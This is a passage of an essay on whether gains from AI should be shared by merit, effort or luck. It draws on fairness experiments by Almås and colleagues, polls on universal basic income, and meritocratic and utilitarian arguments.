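
Suppose one designer draws a logo in five hours and another produces an equally good one in an hour with AI. The client gets the same benefit from both, so if pay followed contribution alone, he would pay them equally. If he pays the second designer less, he is probably rewarding effort, or doubting that the contribution was really hers. Hurka's formula, which multiplies contribution by effort, would support the lower pay. A utilitarian would usually oppose it, because it gives people a reason to avoid a tool that saves them four hours, or to lie about using it.

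The participants were judging someone who used a tool that other people had built, so their answers don't show that people think AI companies deserve less too. The participants might give the tool's inventors more credit for the same reason that they gave its users less.

Polls on sharing the gains are harder to interpret, because answers depend on the recipients named in the question. In a 2017 Gallup survey of about 3,300 American adults, sponsored by Northeastern University, 48 per cent supported a universal basic income to help workers displaced by AI. About four in five supporters thought the companies that benefit from AI should pay higher taxes to fund it. The survey came five years before ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed a good deal since.

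Respondents in the global spectator study also rated a broader statement, "In your country, the economic differences between the rich and the poor are unfair", on a scale from 1 to 5. According to the draft results, people in most countries thought present inequality unfair and wanted their government to reduce it, with the United States as the most striking exception.

### Popular belief as evidence

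Mulligan, who wants people's incomes to match their merits, treats popular belief as evidence about justice. If a theory implies that a lazy worker and an excellent one should get the same, and nearly everybody finds that unfair, he counts this against the theory. Philosophers often test theories against their own intuitions, so it is reasonable to check whether other people share them.

The spectator experiments give Mulligan some support. In the 2020 study by Almås and colleagues, meritocrats were the largest group in both the United States and Norway, and spectators in every subgroup examined accepted more inequality when it came from performance rather than luck. But meritocrats were a minority in both countries. If the beliefs of Canadians are evidence that luck should not determine incomes, the beliefs of Chinese people are evidence that it may. Mulligan would need a reason to trust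 the Canadians' judgement more, other than that they agree with him.

A utilitarian can explain the same beliefs as useful habits. Parents and teachers praise effort, employers pay for results, and societies that do this tend to produce more. People then come to feel that good work deserves a reward even when the reward can't achieve anything, as in the merit condition, where the work was finished and the workers would never learn who had first received the $6. Fairness also has practical effects. Fehr and Wu (2026) note that workers reduce their effort after pay cuts they consider unfair, and that people punish those who don't contribute to joint projects.

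This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the beliefs are false. People may have learned to count because it was useful, but that doesn't make arithmetic false. Caring about other people's welfare is useful too, so if usefulness discredits a belief, it also discredits the utilitarian's starting point. The explanation is better than Mulligan's at predicting where the belief should change. If rewarding effort matters because effort produces things, there will be less reason to do it once machines produce nearly everything. Mulligan would expect merit to matter for its own sake even then.

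### Gains that almost nobody earned

Both workers in the luck condition had completed the same task, which limits its use as a guide to dividing AI's gains, even though it looks like the best one. Someone who thinks people deserve rewards for effort would also split the $6 equally. We therefore can't tell how many of the 53.5 per cent of Americans who split it equally would share with a stranger who had done nothing. Most people who would receive a dividend from AI companies are in that stranger's position.

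The meritocratic formula also gives odd results when people do very little. Suppose machines produce $3 million in a year, while Ana works for two hours and Ben for one, equally productively. Applied to the whole sum, the formula gives Ana $2 million and Ben $1 million, although she worked only one hour more. If neither of them works at all, the formula is undefined, because it divides zero by zero. Many meritocrats would probably pay Ana a bit more for her extra hour and split the rest equally as manna, but the spectators in the experiments never faced that choice.

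The source of a real fortune is also less clear than the source of the $6. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden find that mistakes in reasoning can make meritocrats act as if they held a different view. Suppose that chance decides who gets rich in four cases out of five and performance decides in the fifth. The richer of two people then has only a 60 per cent chance of being the better performer. A meritocrat who forgets how often chance decides will take the fortune as proof of merit and leave it alone, like a libertarian. One who ignores what the fortune suggests about performance will see no difference in merit between the two people and split the money equally, like an egalitarian. People who seem to disagree about whether an AI founder's wealth is just may therefore disagree about how much of it came from luck.

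Small stakes seem to be less of a problem. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that high stakes did not significantly change the fairness views they measured, and that most people took positions between strict equality and accepting every inequality. Still, no researcher can offer stakes like those of transformative AI. The cost condition is a weaker guide, because the $6 already existed and redistribution could only shrink it. A tax on AI companies might also delay new products, which the spectators had no reason to consider.

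Finally, unlike spectators dividing other people's money, voters would be dividing money they hoped to receive or feared losing. In a Norwegian experiment that Almås and colleagues describe, 15-year-olds were paired after each had earned 50 kroner, and one of each pair was free to divide the 100 kroner. On average, the ones dividing the money gave away less than half, though closer to half than to nothing. Experience also changes people's views. Barr, Miller and Ubeda (2016) found that people who had been unemployed were less willing to respect what others had earned. If AI put millions of people out of work, support for rewarding performance might fall among them while the owners of the machines were claiming to deserve their profits.
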